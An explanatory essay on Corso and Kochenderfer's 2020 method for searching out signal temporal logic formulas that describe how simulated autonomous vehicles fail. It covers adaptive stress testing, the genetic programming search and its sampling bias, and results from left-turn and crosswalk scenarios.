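# Corso and Kochenderfer on describing the failures of autonomous systems in temporal logic

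## What does adaptive stress testing find, and what does it leave unexplained?

Safety validation means checking, usually in simulation, whether a system behaves safely in its intended environment. Developers of self-driving cars and aircraft collision avoidance systems rely on simulation because real-world tests are slow, costly and sometimes dangerous, and mature systems rarely fail. A good search program can make a simulated car crash repeatedly, but working out from those crashes what is wrong with the car is a separate job. In *Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Anthony Corso and Mykel Kochenderfer proposed doing both at once by searching for a short logical formula that describes what the surroundings must do for the car to crash.

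Corso received a doctorate in aeronautics and astronautics from Stanford in 2021, was executive director of the Stanford Center for AI Safety until 2024, and is now chief technology officer of Terra AI, which he co-founded. Kochenderfer is an associate professor of aeronautics and astronautics at Stanford and, according to the center's *Our People* page, one of its co-directors. He came to Stanford from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where his early work led to the ACAS X program for preventing aircraft collisions, according to the Stanford TomKat Center's *Mykel Kochenderfer* profile.

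### The problem and its three goals

A *system under test*, such as the software that drives a car, runs inside a simulator. Testers treat it as a *black box*, which means they run it and observe it without using any knowledge of its internal design. A *disturbance* is a chance event in the simulation, such as another driver braking, a pedestrian speeding up or a sensor giving a wrong reading. The sequence of disturbances over one simulated run is a *disturbance trajectory*, written $x$. A probability model $p(x)$, which experts write down or fit to data, gives the likelihood of each trajectory. The tester also defines what counts as a failure, and $E$ is the set of trajectories that end in one. If the failure is a crash, $x \in E$ means that the sequence of disturbances $x$ makes the car crash.

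Stanford AI Lab, in a blog post on black-box methods, and Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three goals that a tester might have:

- Falsification: find any $x$ such that $x \in E$.
- Most likely failure analysis: find the $x$ that maximizes $p(x)$, subject to $x \in E$.
- Failure probability estimation: compute $P_{\text{fail}}$, the chance that a trajectory drawn from $p$ falls in $E$.

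An engineer looking for unknown flaws can start with falsification, but a body certifying an aircraft system needs the probability of failure. None of the three can prove that a system is safe, though a black-box search that finds no failures adds some confidence. Formal verification can prove that a system has no failures, but it needs a mathematical model of the system and is difficult to apply to large systems.

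The blog post also treats interpreting a system's failure modes as part of validation, alongside testing and performance evaluation, because engineers need to understand the flaws to fix them in the next version. *Algorithms for Validation*, a later textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, likewise covers explainability along with falsification and failure probability. However, the three formal goals don't include interpretation. Failure probability estimation returns a number, while falsification and most likely failure analysis each return a trajectory that someone still has to examine to work out what went wrong.

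### How adaptive stress testing finds a likely failure

Adaptive stress testing is a method for most likely failure analysis. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for aircraft, and *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gave a fuller account, which this description follows. The method looks for likely failures because in many settings a tester can almost always force a crash. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the wrong lane too late for any driver, human or automated, to avoid it. A probability model ranks such unlikely crashes below more likely ones.

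Random sampling from the model is a poor way to find these failures because they are rare and the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of time steps. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions. At each step, an agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, which depends only on the current state and the action. Here the agent is an adversary that controls the environment, and its actions are the disturbances, such as how hard a pedestrian accelerates in the next fraction of a second. After each action, the simulator advances one step, the system under test responds as it normally would, and the agent receives a reward. Over many simulated runs, reinforcement learning (a family of methods that learn by trial and reward) steers the agent toward disturbances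 that earn high rewards.

The reward for disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$ is

$$
R(s_t, x_t) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without a failure} \\ \log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}
$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus of zero or more, and $d$ is the miss distance, a measure of how close the run came to failing. For two aircraft, $d$ is the distance between them at their closest point. The penalty $-d$ guides the search before it has found any failure, because a near miss scores better than a wide one.

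Reinforcement learning maximizes a sum of rewards, but the probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities at each step. The logarithm in the third line turns that product into a sum. For example, two disturbances with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 earn $\log 0.5 + \log 0.1 = \log 0.05$, which is the logarithm of the probability that both occur. If the gap between $R_E$ and $-d$ is large enough, the agent earns the most reward by finding the most likely failure. The reward ignores severity, so a slight scrape earns the same bonus as a head-on collision.

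Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of the choices tried so far. Each simulated run follows promising branches, with a bonus for those seldom visited, adds a new branch when it reaches the edge of the tree, and finishes with random choices. The final reward then updates the estimated value of every choice along the way. The aircraft software was a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the search chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator instead of choosing the disturbances directly. Because the same sequence of seeds always reproduces the same run, the search can return to any earlier point by replaying the seeds that led there, without reading the simulator's state.

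Deep reinforcement learning is the main alternative to tree search. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to read the simulator's state and propose disturbances for a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. The network found likelier collisions than tree search in all three crosswalk set-ups, and Koren and colleagues report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps. Their figures support that in two of the set-ups, but in the third the network needed 800,000 steps against 1.85 million for tree search, or about 43%. The tree-search counts are also high because the team multiplied the average of 100 runs by 100, to reflect the number of runs needed for confidence in the result.

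Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on a prototype of ACAS X, the next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System, which monitors nearby traffic and tells pilots to climb, descend or hold when a collision threatens. They simulated 100 two-aircraft encounters, with starting positions drawn from a statistical model of US radar data. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of the encounters. Ordinary random sampling, given the same computing time, found none at any of the time budgets they tried. For the other 82 encounters, the results don't show whether the search missed a near mid-air collision or no sequence of disturbances could produce one from that starting point.

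In one of the 18, the system instructs the first pilot to climb, and the simulated pilot takes five seconds to respond. During those five seconds the two aircraft cross in altitude, so the first aircraft begins its climb from below the other. The system later reverses its instruction, but the pilot's delay makes the reversal come too late, and the near-collision happens 36 seconds into the encounter. The trajectory has a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$, which is useful for ranking it against other trajectories but is not the probability that such an encounter will occur.

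### One trajectory at a time

People worked out that account of the five-second delay by studying the trajectory. The search itself returns the highest-scoring run, as a list of disturbances or of seeds that reproduce them. In the crosswalk tests, each pedestrian contributes six numbers per time step: two for acceleration and four for errors in the car's measurements of position and velocity. Over the 100 steps that Koren and colleagues allowed for tree search, a single pedestrian can contribute as many as 600 numbers. Most of them may have had nothing to do with the crash. A reader cannot tell from one example which ones mattered, or how far the others could change before the car would have stopped safely. Corso and Kochenderfer start from the complaint that failure trajectories are often high-dimensional and therefore hard to interpret.

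Lee and colleagues sorted their near-collisions by hand into groups such as badly timed vertical maneuvers, fast turns, pilots who first moved against the instruction, and sudden aggressive climbs or descents. Even then, few near-collisions had a single cause. Sorting by hand is manageable with 18 cases but much less attractive with several hundred.

Some failures also teach a designer little, even once they are understood. In two of the three crosswalk set-ups the pedestrian was to blame for the collision, and Koren and colleagues concede that these cases don't show the designer how to improve the car. The other set-up was more useful because it revealed a fault in the driving software, which did not respond to pedestrians until they stepped into the road and so had very little time to react. The obvious remedy was to extend its sensing beyond the curb. To diagnose the fault, someone had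 to know how the software worked and look at the paths, even though the scene had only one pedestrian and no other traffic.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019), Corso, Du and colleagues changed the reward to favor collisions in which the car broke formal driving rules. In a separate experiment, they changed it to favor failures unlike those already found. With the original reward, that experiment produced 25 failures, all involving a pedestrian moving too close to a stopped car. With the altered reward, it produced 15 failures of that type, 4 in which the car failed to brake enough for a pedestrian, and 6 in which one car came too close to another.

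More variety means better raw material. It still leaves 25 trajectories for someone to read.

### Explaining failures after the search

Describing many trajectories at once requires a language for events in time, such as temporal logic. The descriptions here mainly use two of its operators, "always" and "eventually". "Always" means that a condition is true at every moment of a period, for example that two aircraft stay outside near-collision range. "Eventually" means that a condition is true at one or more moments, for example that a car comes within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. Both examples come from the survey by Corso and colleagues, where they state what a system ought to do, but the same operators can also describe how a system fails.

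*Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) builds on the decision tree, a classifier that sorts records through a series of yes-or-no tests. An ordinary tree tests whether one measurement is above or below a threshold. With data recorded over time, that means one measurement at one moment, so the same maneuver two seconds later can fall on the other side of the threshold. Lee and colleagues replaced the thresholds with temporal logic formulas, which a computer assembles from a grammar, a set of rules for building valid expressions. They called the results *grammar-based decision trees*.

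Training starts with all the records in one group. A search (genetic programming, an evolutionary method, did best) looks for the formula $e$ that splits the group with the lowest value of

$$
f(e) = w_1 I_G + w_2 N_e .
$$

The term $I_G$ is the total Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the two resulting groups are. A group that contains only near-collisions, or none, contributes 0, and an even mixture contributes 0.5. The term $N_e$ approximates the formula's complexity by counting the nodes in the tree of grammar rules that generates it. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set the relative importance of the two terms, so a longer formula is preferred only if it splits the records cleanly enough to offset its length. The procedure then repeats on each group until every record in a group has the same label or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

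Lee and colleagues first tried this on recordings of words signed in Australian Sign Language, where anyone can check the answer against a video. The tree separated "same" and "different" from six other words by whether the left little finger was fully bent. Its accuracy averaged 0.987, compared with 0.759 for an ordinary decision tree.

The aircraft dataset was much larger, with 10,000 simulated encounters from the stress testing of another ACAS X prototype. Of these, 863 were near mid-air collisions. Each encounter had 77 attributes recorded once a second for 50 time steps, or 3,850 values. The attributes covered the state of both aircraft, the pilots' commands and the output of the collision avoidance system. The trees reached an average accuracy of 0.959 and an F1 score of 0.878 on encounters held back from training.

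The accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that always predicted "no collision" would be right 91% of the time. The F1 score is the better guide because it combines missed cases and false alarms, and Lee and colleagues averaged it over the two classes so that the rare one counts equally. The "no collision" classifier would score about 0.48. An ordinary decision tree scored 0.804, so the temporal formulas capture something that fixed thresholds miss.

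Each end point of the tree is a category, described by the combination of all the answers on the path to it. One of the trained trees had 16 categories, six of them for near-collisions. In the sixth, the two aircraft receive their first instructions at different times and cross in altitude while one pilot has yet to respond. When the pilots do act, they bring the aircraft closer together, and a late change of instruction fails to prevent the near-collision. The stress testing team had identified essentially the same pattern by hand in the 36-second encounter above. The trees recovered it from a different prototype's data, which is a good sign for the method. However, some categories were based on very little data, and the first contained only two encounters.

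Lee and colleagues admit that logical expressions can be dense, and they give a mechanical rule for turning them into English. Each grammar rule and symbol gets a sentence fragment. "Eventually" becomes "at some point," "always" becomes "for all time," and a variable becomes a phrase such as "vertical rate." The program joins the fragments in the order the grammar built the formula. In their example, a formula with "eventually" and two true-or-false variables becomes "at some point, advisory is active and pilot is responding."

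The translation is readable enough, but it leaves the logical structure unchanged, and the paper already uses square brackets to separate the parts of its short examples. The aircraft formulas averaged 5.4 symbols. A tree with 16 categories and a maximum depth of four has four formulas above every end point, so a full description takes roughly 20 symbols, some of them negated. Lee and colleagues measured interpretability by counting symbols and did not test it with readers. Their prose account of the sixth category also draws on knowledge that no formula over these attributes contains, such as why instructions are hard to time when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude.

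The trees are also limited because they need a large set of runs that someone has already generated and labeled, so they can describe only the kinds of failure that the earlier search found. Their formulas may also refer to the system's own behavior, such as whether an instruction is active, which a tester can observe but cannot set directly. Corso and Kochenderfer's method searches directly for a failure description, a formula $\varphi$ about the disturbances alone, such that any disturbance trajectory satisfying it should make the system fail.

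## How does the 2020 method turn failures into a formula?

Corso and Kochenderfer write the failure description $\varphi$ in *signal temporal logic* (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured quantities behave over time. A simple example is "the pedestrian accelerates at more than 1 meter per second squared throughout the first two seconds." Many disturbance trajectories satisfy that formula, because it does not constrain the sensor errors or anything that happens after two seconds. Their method produces such a formula as its output, whereas most falsification work takes one as input.

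### The objective and the cost

The method looks for a formula whose trajectories are as likely as possible while still making the system fail:

$$
\varphi^{*} = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x \mid \varphi)}\big[\,p(x)\,\big] \quad \text{subject to } x \in E .
$$

Here $p(x \mid \varphi)$ is the probability model restricted to trajectories that satisfy $\varphi$ and rescaled so its total probability is 1. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over draws from that restricted model, and the plain $E$ is still the set of failures. Adaptive stress testing also gives higher scores to likely failures, but it scores one trajectory at a time, while this objective scores a whole family of them.

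A black-box tester usually cannot check the constraint exactly. Infinitely many trajectories may satisfy $\varphi$, and the simulator reveals the outcome of only one per run. The method therefore draws $N$ trajectories that satisfy the formula, simulates each one, and minimizes

$$
c(\varphi) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}\{x_i \in E\},
$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{x_i \in E\}$ is 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't.

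The cost doesn't quite match the objective, which requires every trajectory that satisfies the formula to fail. The cost is the failure rate multiplied by the average likelihood of the failures, with a minus sign in front. Suppose every trajectory that satisfies formula A fails, with an average likelihood of 0.002. Only half of those that satisfy formula B fail, but these failures have an average likelihood of 0.005. A has a cost of −0.002 and B has a cost of −0.0025, so the search ranks B above A, even though B describes failure correctly only half the time.

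Likelihood can easily outweigh the failure rate, because $p(x)$ is a product over time steps. Increasing the probability at each step by 1.4% doubles the product over 50 steps, enough to offset halving the failure rate. An engineer should therefore check a formula's failure rate separately from its cost before relying on it.

The cost also gives no credit for a near miss. If none of a formula's $N$ runs ends in a failure, its cost is 0, whether the car stopped an inch from the pedestrian or a block away. Corso and colleagues describe a cost for single trajectories that avoids this:

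$$
c'(x) = \begin{cases} c_{\text{safe}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ does not cause a failure} \\ -p(x) & \text{if } x \text{ causes a failure.} \end{cases}
$$

The term $c_{\text{safe}}$ measures how safe the run was, for example by the miss distance. When the system's requirement is an STL formula, a tester can instead use the formula's *robustness*, which is large when the run stays far from violating the requirement and negative when the run violates it. According to Stanford AI Lab, a weighted combination, $c_{\text{safe}}(x) - \lambda p(x)$, may be easier to optimize in practice than the two-part version. The 2020 cost amounts to the two-part version with $c_{\text{safe}}$ set to zero, so it cannot guide the search until some formula produces a failure.

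### Searching the space of formulas

The candidate formulas come from a grammar. Its smallest pieces are comparisons between a disturbance and a number, such as $x \le 5$. The rules join comparisons with "and" and "or," and place them under "always" or "eventually" with a time interval. A computer can generate any number of valid formulas by applying the rules at random. Each formula is a tree, with the outermost operator at the top and the comparisons at the bottom.

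Corso and Kochenderfer limit these trees to a depth of 10. This still allows very long formulas, since a tree of ten levels that branches in two at every level ends in 512 comparisons. The cost function also doesn't penalize length, whereas the score that Lee and colleagues used for their decision trees penalized every node. In principle, the search could return a formula too long for anyone to want to read.

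Genetic programming does the searching. It starts with a population of 1,000 random formulas and estimates the cost of each. It then builds a new population of the same size, mostly from low-cost formulas, and repeats this for 30 generations. Each new formula comes from one of three operations:

- Reproduction (probability 0.3) copies an existing formula unchanged.
- Crossover (probability 0.3) swaps a piece of one formula for a piece of the same kind from another. For example, "always $x \le 5$" and "eventually $x \ge 3$" can produce "always $x \ge 3$."
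- Mutation (probability 0.4) replaces a piece with a new random one, such as a different threshold or time interval.

Crossover can help only if parts of a good formula are useful in other formulas. That is plausible here, because a condition that brings the pedestrian into the road early will probably matter in many different crashes.

The search involves about 30,000 cost estimates, each of which takes $N$ simulated runs, so $N = 10$ would mean 300,000 runs. The estimates are noisy because they depend on random draws, and the formula that wins so many noisy comparisons has probably been lucky. A fresh set of samples gives a more accurate estimate of how often its trajectories fail.

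The public code, *Interpretable Safety Validation* from the Stanford Intelligent Systems Laboratory (SISL), defaults to the same population size, number of generations, depth and probabilities. The tester supplies the probability model for the disturbances and the function that scores each sample, so the tester can add credit for near misses or a penalty for runs that end safely. The tester can also choose the distribution that supplies thresholds for comparisons such as $x < 0.5$.

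### From a formula to bounds on the disturbances

To estimate the cost of a formula, the method needs trajectories that satisfy it. Drawing trajectories from $p(x)$ and discarding those that don't satisfy the formula can take far too many draws. If a formula requires a condition with probability 0.1 to hold at each of ten independent steps, only one draw in ten billion will satisfy it on average.

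Corso and Kochenderfer's algorithm works backward from the formula. It starts at the top of the formula's tree by requiring the whole formula to be TRUE, then passes requirements down until it reaches the comparisons. It labels each part of the formula TRUE, FALSE or ARBITRARY, where ARBITRARY means that either value will do.

| Operator | If the result must be TRUE | If the result must be FALSE |
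|---|---|---|
| A and B | A and B both TRUE | one of them FALSE, the other ARBITRARY |
| A or B | one of them TRUE, the other ARBITRARY | A and B both FALSE |
| always A | A TRUE at every step in the interval | A FALSE at one step, ARBITRARY at the rest |
| eventually A | A TRUE at one step, ARBITRARY at the rest | A FALSE at every step in the interval |

When the table allows more than one option, the algorithm picks one at random. If a part's result is ARBITRARY, so is everything below it. FALSE labels arise under a negation, because a negation that must be TRUE needs the part below it to be FALSE.

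The aim is to restrict the disturbances as little as possible. Requiring both A and B would also make "A or B" true, but it would exclude trajectories in which only one holds. With the ARBITRARY label, B can be true or false.

Take a single disturbance $x$ over time steps 0 to 4, and the formula "always $x \le 5$ on [0,1] and eventually $x \ge 3$ on [0,2]":

$$
\square_{[0,1]}(x \le 5) \;\wedge\; \lozenge_{[0,2]}(x \ge 3).
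$$

The square means "always," the diamond "eventually" and the wedge "and." The whole formula must be TRUE, so both halves must be TRUE. "Always" requires $x \le 5$ at steps 0 and 1. "Eventually" requires $x \ge 3$ at step 0, 1 or 2, and the algorithm picks which. Suppose it picks step 1.

| Step | $x \le 5$ | $x \ge 3$ | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | TRUE | ARBITRARY | $x \le 5$ |
| 1 | TRUE | TRUE | $3 \le x \le 5$ |
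| 2 | outside the interval | ARBITRARY | any |
| 3 | outside the interval | outside the interval | any |
| 4 | outside the interval | outside the interval | any |

Step 1 is now bounded on both sides, step 0 has only an upper bound, and steps 2 to 4 have no bounds. If the algorithm had picked step 2, $x$ could have been 9 there, because "always" covers only steps 0 and 1.

Some choices create contradictions. If the first half of the formula were "always $x \le 2$," picking step 1 would require a number that is both at most 2 and at least 3, so only step 2 would work. A program has to detect such contradictions and either choose again or discard the attempt.

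### Drawing trajectories within the bounds

If the disturbances at different steps are independent, the method draws the value at each step from that step's own distribution, cut off at the bounds. In the example, it draws the value for step 1 from the part of the distribution between 3 and 5, and the values for steps 2 to 4 from the full distribution.

Many disturbances aren't independent from one moment to the next. A driver who is braking hard now will probably still be braking a tenth of a second later. For such cases Corso and Kochenderfer use a *Gaussian process*, a probability model for a quantity that varies over time. In this model, the values at any finite set of times have a joint normal distribution. A mean function gives the expected value at each time, and a covariance function determines how closely the values at two times are related. If values at nearby times are strongly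 related, the process produces smooth curves.

Bounds are harder to handle here, because a bound at one step affects which values are likely at every other step. The bounded values have to come from a truncated multivariate normal distribution, which is a joint normal distribution restricted to the permitted region. Drawing from the full distribution and rejecting samples outside the region is slow when the region is improbable. Corso and Kochenderfer cite a faster method from Botev's *The Normal Law Under Linear Restrictions* (2016). It shifts the sampling distribution toward the permitted region, using optimization to find a good shift. The samples are exact and independent, whereas earlier methods for high-dimensional problems were typically approximate.

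*Gaussian processes with linear operator inequality constraints* (2019) uses Botev's method within a more general procedure, which also gives a way to treat the free steps. The procedure first draws values for the bounded points, then draws the other points from an ordinary normal distribution. The mean of that distribution depends on the values already drawn, but its covariance is the same for every sample.

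In the worked example, the formula sets no bounds on steps 2 to 4, but the values at other steps still influence them. Suppose that $x$ has a mean of 0 and a constant variance, and that each value depends on the past only through the value before it, with a correlation of 0.9. If the value at step 1 is 3.2, the distribution for step 2 is centered on 2.88. A formula that bounds only a few steps can therefore affect a large part of the trajectory.

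### The samples do not quite follow $p(x \mid \varphi)$

Every trajectory drawn this way satisfies the formula, but some appear too often and others too rarely. The random choice of a step for "eventually" causes this error, whose size can be calculated from the published algorithm.

For "eventually A" over three independent steps, where A has a probability of 0.1 at each, the algorithm picks one step uniformly, makes A true there and leaves the other two to chance. A then holds only at the chosen step if it is false at both other steps, which has probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

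Under the true conditional distribution, the probability is

$$
\frac{3 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^2}{1 - 0.9^3} = \frac{0.243}{0.271} \approx 0.90 .
$$

| Number of steps at which A holds | The method's samples | True distribution $p(x \mid \varphi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 89.7% |
| 2 | 18% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.4% |

The method draws too many trajectories in which A holds more than once, because it can reach them in more than one way. If A holds at steps 0 and 2, the algorithm could have picked either step. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, studied a sampler with the same effect. Their interest was in failures of electrical grids, but the sampler dates back at least to 1983 work on counting problems. It picks one event at random and then draws $x$ given that the event occurs. As a result, it draws each $x$ in proportion to $p(x)$ multiplied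 by $S(x)$, the number of events that occur in $x$.

The remedy is to weight each sample by $1/S(x)$. In the example, the weights turn 81%, 18% and 1% into 0.81, 0.09 and 0.0033, and dividing these by their sum, 0.9033, gives the correct percentages. Multiplying this sum by 0.3, the total of the three separate probabilities, gives 0.271, the probability that a trajectory from the original model satisfies the formula.

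The error is larger when the steps aren't equally likely. Suppose A has a probability of 0.1 at one step and 0.001 at another. Among trajectories that satisfy "eventually A," about 1% have A at the rarer step, but uniform picking puts A there in about 50% of samples. Owen and colleagues avoid this by picking each event in proportion to its probability. Correcting the error takes more work with nested operators, because the program must count all the ways it could have produced a given trajectory.

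The failures are still real, because the simulator confirms each one. But the cost averages over the wrong mixture of trajectories, so it can change which of two formulas has the lower cost. For the same reason, the failure rate among the method's samples is not exactly the failure rate under $p(x \mid \varphi)$.

### What a description adds to an example

In his doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, Corso (2021) explains the purpose of the formulas by comparing them with scenario-based testing, in which people specify kinds of situation in advance. Scenarios give a high-level description of what went wrong, but they can miss failures that nobody foresaw. A formula found by search is meant to describe those failures at the same high level.

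An engineer can also use a good formula to generate hundreds of related failures, whereas a single failing trajectory can only be replayed. After changing the driving software, the engineer can test it on all of them again. If the new software handles the original trajectory but still fails on most of the others, the fix was too narrow.

The formula also helps show which disturbances matter. If nearly all the samples fail, the disturbances that the formula doesn't constrain can vary as usual without preventing the failure.

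A disturbance can appear in the formula without contributing to the crash. The cost function favors likely trajectories, and holding an irrelevant disturbance close to its most probable value makes a trajectory likelier. For example, holding an independent, normally distributed sensor error near its mean multiplies the average likelihood by up to $\sqrt{2}$ at each step, or up to 32 over ten steps, even if the car never uses the sensor. An engineer can check whether a condition matters by deleting it from the formula and seeing whether the failure rate drops.

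### Sufficient and complete descriptions

A failure description is *sufficient* if every trajectory that satisfies it causes a failure, and *complete* if every trajectory that causes a failure satisfies it. For example, if a car crashes whenever a pedestrian runs into the road, and also whenever its sensor overestimates a distance by five meters, then "a pedestrian runs into the road" is sufficient but not complete, because it leaves out the sensor failures.

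The 2020 objective rewards only sufficiency and can penalize completeness. If the sensor failures are less likely than the pedestrian failures, a formula that covers both has a lower average likelihood than one that covers only the pedestrian failures. The best possible score belongs to a formula that admits just the single most likely failure, so the description stays general because the grammar is limited.

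Missing a failure mode matters because different modes can need different repairs. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Counterexample Classification against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* that violations of one requirement can have different causes and reveal different defects. To find a second mode, a tester could run the search again and count only failures that don't satisfy the first formula. Each round would add a description, but the tester couldn't tell when the list was complete.

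Sampling cannot prove sufficiency either, though it can provide good evidence. If 299 independent samples from the method's own mixture of trajectories all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the trajectories in that mixture are exceptions.

A sufficient formula puts a lower limit on the overall risk, since the system must fail at least as often as the formula comes true, but it gives no upper limit. For that, Corso and colleagues describe measures of coverage, such as a confidence bound on the failure probability or the size of the largest region of disturbance space that contains no tests. A search that concentrates its samples where it has already found failures will do badly on the second measure. Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure a tester can be of a system's safety when a search has found no failure, and suggests that the answer will require algorithms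 with guarantees of convergence. Thirty generations of genetic programming have no such guarantee, so if they find no failure, the system may be safe or the search may have stopped too soon.

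## What did the method find in its two driving tests?

Corso and Kochenderfer tried their search in two simulated situations: an unprotected left turn, where a car has to find a gap in traffic, and a crosswalk with one pedestrian. In both, a failure meant a collision. The system they tested was a short set of driving rules, far simpler than the software in a commercial self-driving car.

### The car and the baseline

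The rules build on the *intelligent driver model*, a formula from traffic research for how a driver follows the car ahead. On a clear road, the simulated car accelerates toward a chosen speed, and it slows as the gap to the next car closes. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, used the same settings for a left turn at a T-intersection: a target speed of 29 m/s, a minimum gap of 5 meters, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate of 2 m/s². The simulator advances in steps of 0.18 seconds.

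The basic model only covers following another car, so the team added a rule for intersections. A car without the right of way estimates how long it needs to cross, and when each other car will enter and leave the intersection. If another car would still be in the intersection at the end of that time, the first car brakes as if a stopped car were in its way. The estimates assume that other cars keep their current speeds and that their turn signals are accurate.

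As a baseline, Corso and Kochenderfer used *importance sampling*, which replaces the probability model $p$ with another distribution $q$ that produces rare disturbances more often. Stanford AI Lab describes its usual purpose as estimating the probability of failure from few samples. Runs drawn from $q$ contain too many rare events, so the estimate corrects for this by weighting each failure:

$$
P_{\text{fail}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{x_i \in E\}\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} .
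$$

The baseline's task was simpler in the driving tests. Corso and Kochenderfer measured how often its runs ended in a crash and how likely those crashes were, and compared these figures with the same figures for runs that satisfied their formulas.

### The left turn

The other car follows the same driver model, but at each step the simulator can disturb it in one of six ways or leave it alone.

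| Disturbance to the other car | Change in acceleration | Probability per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.976 |
| Medium slowdown | −1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Major slowdown | −3 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Medium speedup | +1.5 m/s² | 0.01 |
| Major speedup | +3 m/s² | 0.001 |
| Turn signal switches on or off | none | 0.001 |
| Driver changes their mind about turning | none | 0.001 |

The other car's turn signal and its driver's intention can change separately, so the car can signal a turn that the driver doesn't intend to make. Corso and colleagues chose the probabilities without driving data, making larger disturbances less likely.

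Corso and Kochenderfer searched from three starting conditions and got a different formula for each. For one condition, the formula requires the other car to accelerate suddenly. Of the runs that satisfied it, 96.8% ended in a collision, compared with 0.8% of the baseline's runs. This suggests that the collisions come from assuming the other car will keep a constant speed. The autonomous car starts its turn because the gap looks long enough, and the other car then arrives early.

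The gap also seems to have been small. The reported likelihood, worked through below, fits a run of 11 steps in which the formula forces two major speedups. Together they add only about 1.1 m/s to the other car's speed. Even if they come at the start, they bring it about 2 meters farther forward by the end of the two-second run, ignoring any change in its normal driving. A car that crashes because of a 2-meter difference was turning with almost no margin. An engineer could respond by requiring a larger gap, but would have to work out the size of the margin separately because the formula describes only the other car.

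From another starting condition, the formula requires a misleading turn signal, and 99.4% of the runs that satisfied it ended in a collision. The weakness here is that the car being tested relies on the signal to predict a turn. One possible fix is to have it wait until the other car also slows down before predicting a turn.

In the remaining case, the formula requires the other car either to switch its signal or to brake hard. Under the intersection rule, the autonomous car may go ahead because it expects the other car to have left the intersection in time. If the other car brakes hard, it is still in the intersection and the two can collide.

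This third formula is much weaker. Its failure rate was 16.4%, about 90 times the baseline's 0.18%, but about five out of six runs that satisfied it ended safely. If the sampling algorithm makes each side of the "or" true half the time, the two sides' failure rates must average 16.4%, so even the better side can't have a failure rate above 33%. The formula therefore describes circumstances that make a crash more likely, but other factors determine whether one happens. The search could still select such a formula because its cost function weighs failure rate against likelihood.

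In all three formulas, another driver does something unexpected, and sometimes something wrong. Whether the car should be expected to handle a driver who signals falsely depends on how often drivers do that, which can't be learned from invented probabilities.

### What the likelihoods measure

Corso and Kochenderfer report a likelihood of about 0.78 for the sudden-acceleration formula, and between 0.11 and 0.15 for the baseline's failures across the three cases. These numbers fit the average probability of a disturbance at a single step. The 0.78 cannot be the probability of a whole trajectory that contains two events with a probability of 0.001 each.

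If the baseline draws all seven disturbances equally often, like the "uniform importance sampling" in the companion paper by Corso and colleagues, the average probability of the disturbance drawn is $1/7 \approx 0.14$, because the seven probabilities sum to 1. This is close to the reported range.

For the formula, a step that it leaves free follows the table of disturbances. The average probability of the disturbance drawn there is

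$$
0.976^2 + 2(0.01)^2 + 4(0.001)^2 \approx 0.953 .
$$

With two forced steps out of 11, the average over the run is

$$
\frac{9 \times 0.953 + 2 \times 0.001}{11} \approx 0.78,
$$

which matches the reported figure. The probability of a whole trajectory with two forced speedups and no other disturbance is far smaller:

$$
0.976^9 \times 0.001^2 \approx 8 \times 10^{-7} .
$$

The per-step average hides most of the difference between a likely failure and an unlikely one. If a formula forced only one event of probability 0.001 in an 11-step run, the average would rise from 0.78 to 0.87, while the probability of the trajectory would rise about a thousandfold, to $8 \times 10^{-4}$. If the search used the per-step average as its measure of likelihood, adding another rare event would have lowered that measure only slightly.

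The same averaging understates the method's advantage. By the reported figures, failures from the sudden-acceleration formula are five or six times as likely as the baseline's. But when all seven disturbances are equally common, an 11-step run contains more than nine disturbances on average, and its typical probability (the geometric mean) under the original model is about $7 \times 10^{-26}$. The trajectory with two speedups is about $10^{19}$ times as likely as that.

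These figures also assume that each step is independent, which is unrealistic for drivers. If a major speedup continued into the next step 90% of the time, two in a row would have a probability of 0.0009 instead of 0.000001. Sudden acceleration could therefore rank much higher among the likely failures under a more realistic model.

### The crosswalk

The crosswalk test follows the one that Koren and colleagues used for adaptive stress testing. The disturbances are again the pedestrian's acceleration and the car's sensor errors, which take continuous values. The pedestrian starts 4 meters away, walking at 1.5 m/s, and the car starts 35 meters away at 11.7 m/s.

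Corso and Kochenderfer ran the search with two noise settings. In both, every sampled run that satisfied the formula ended in a collision, while the baseline's failure rates were 13% and 8%.

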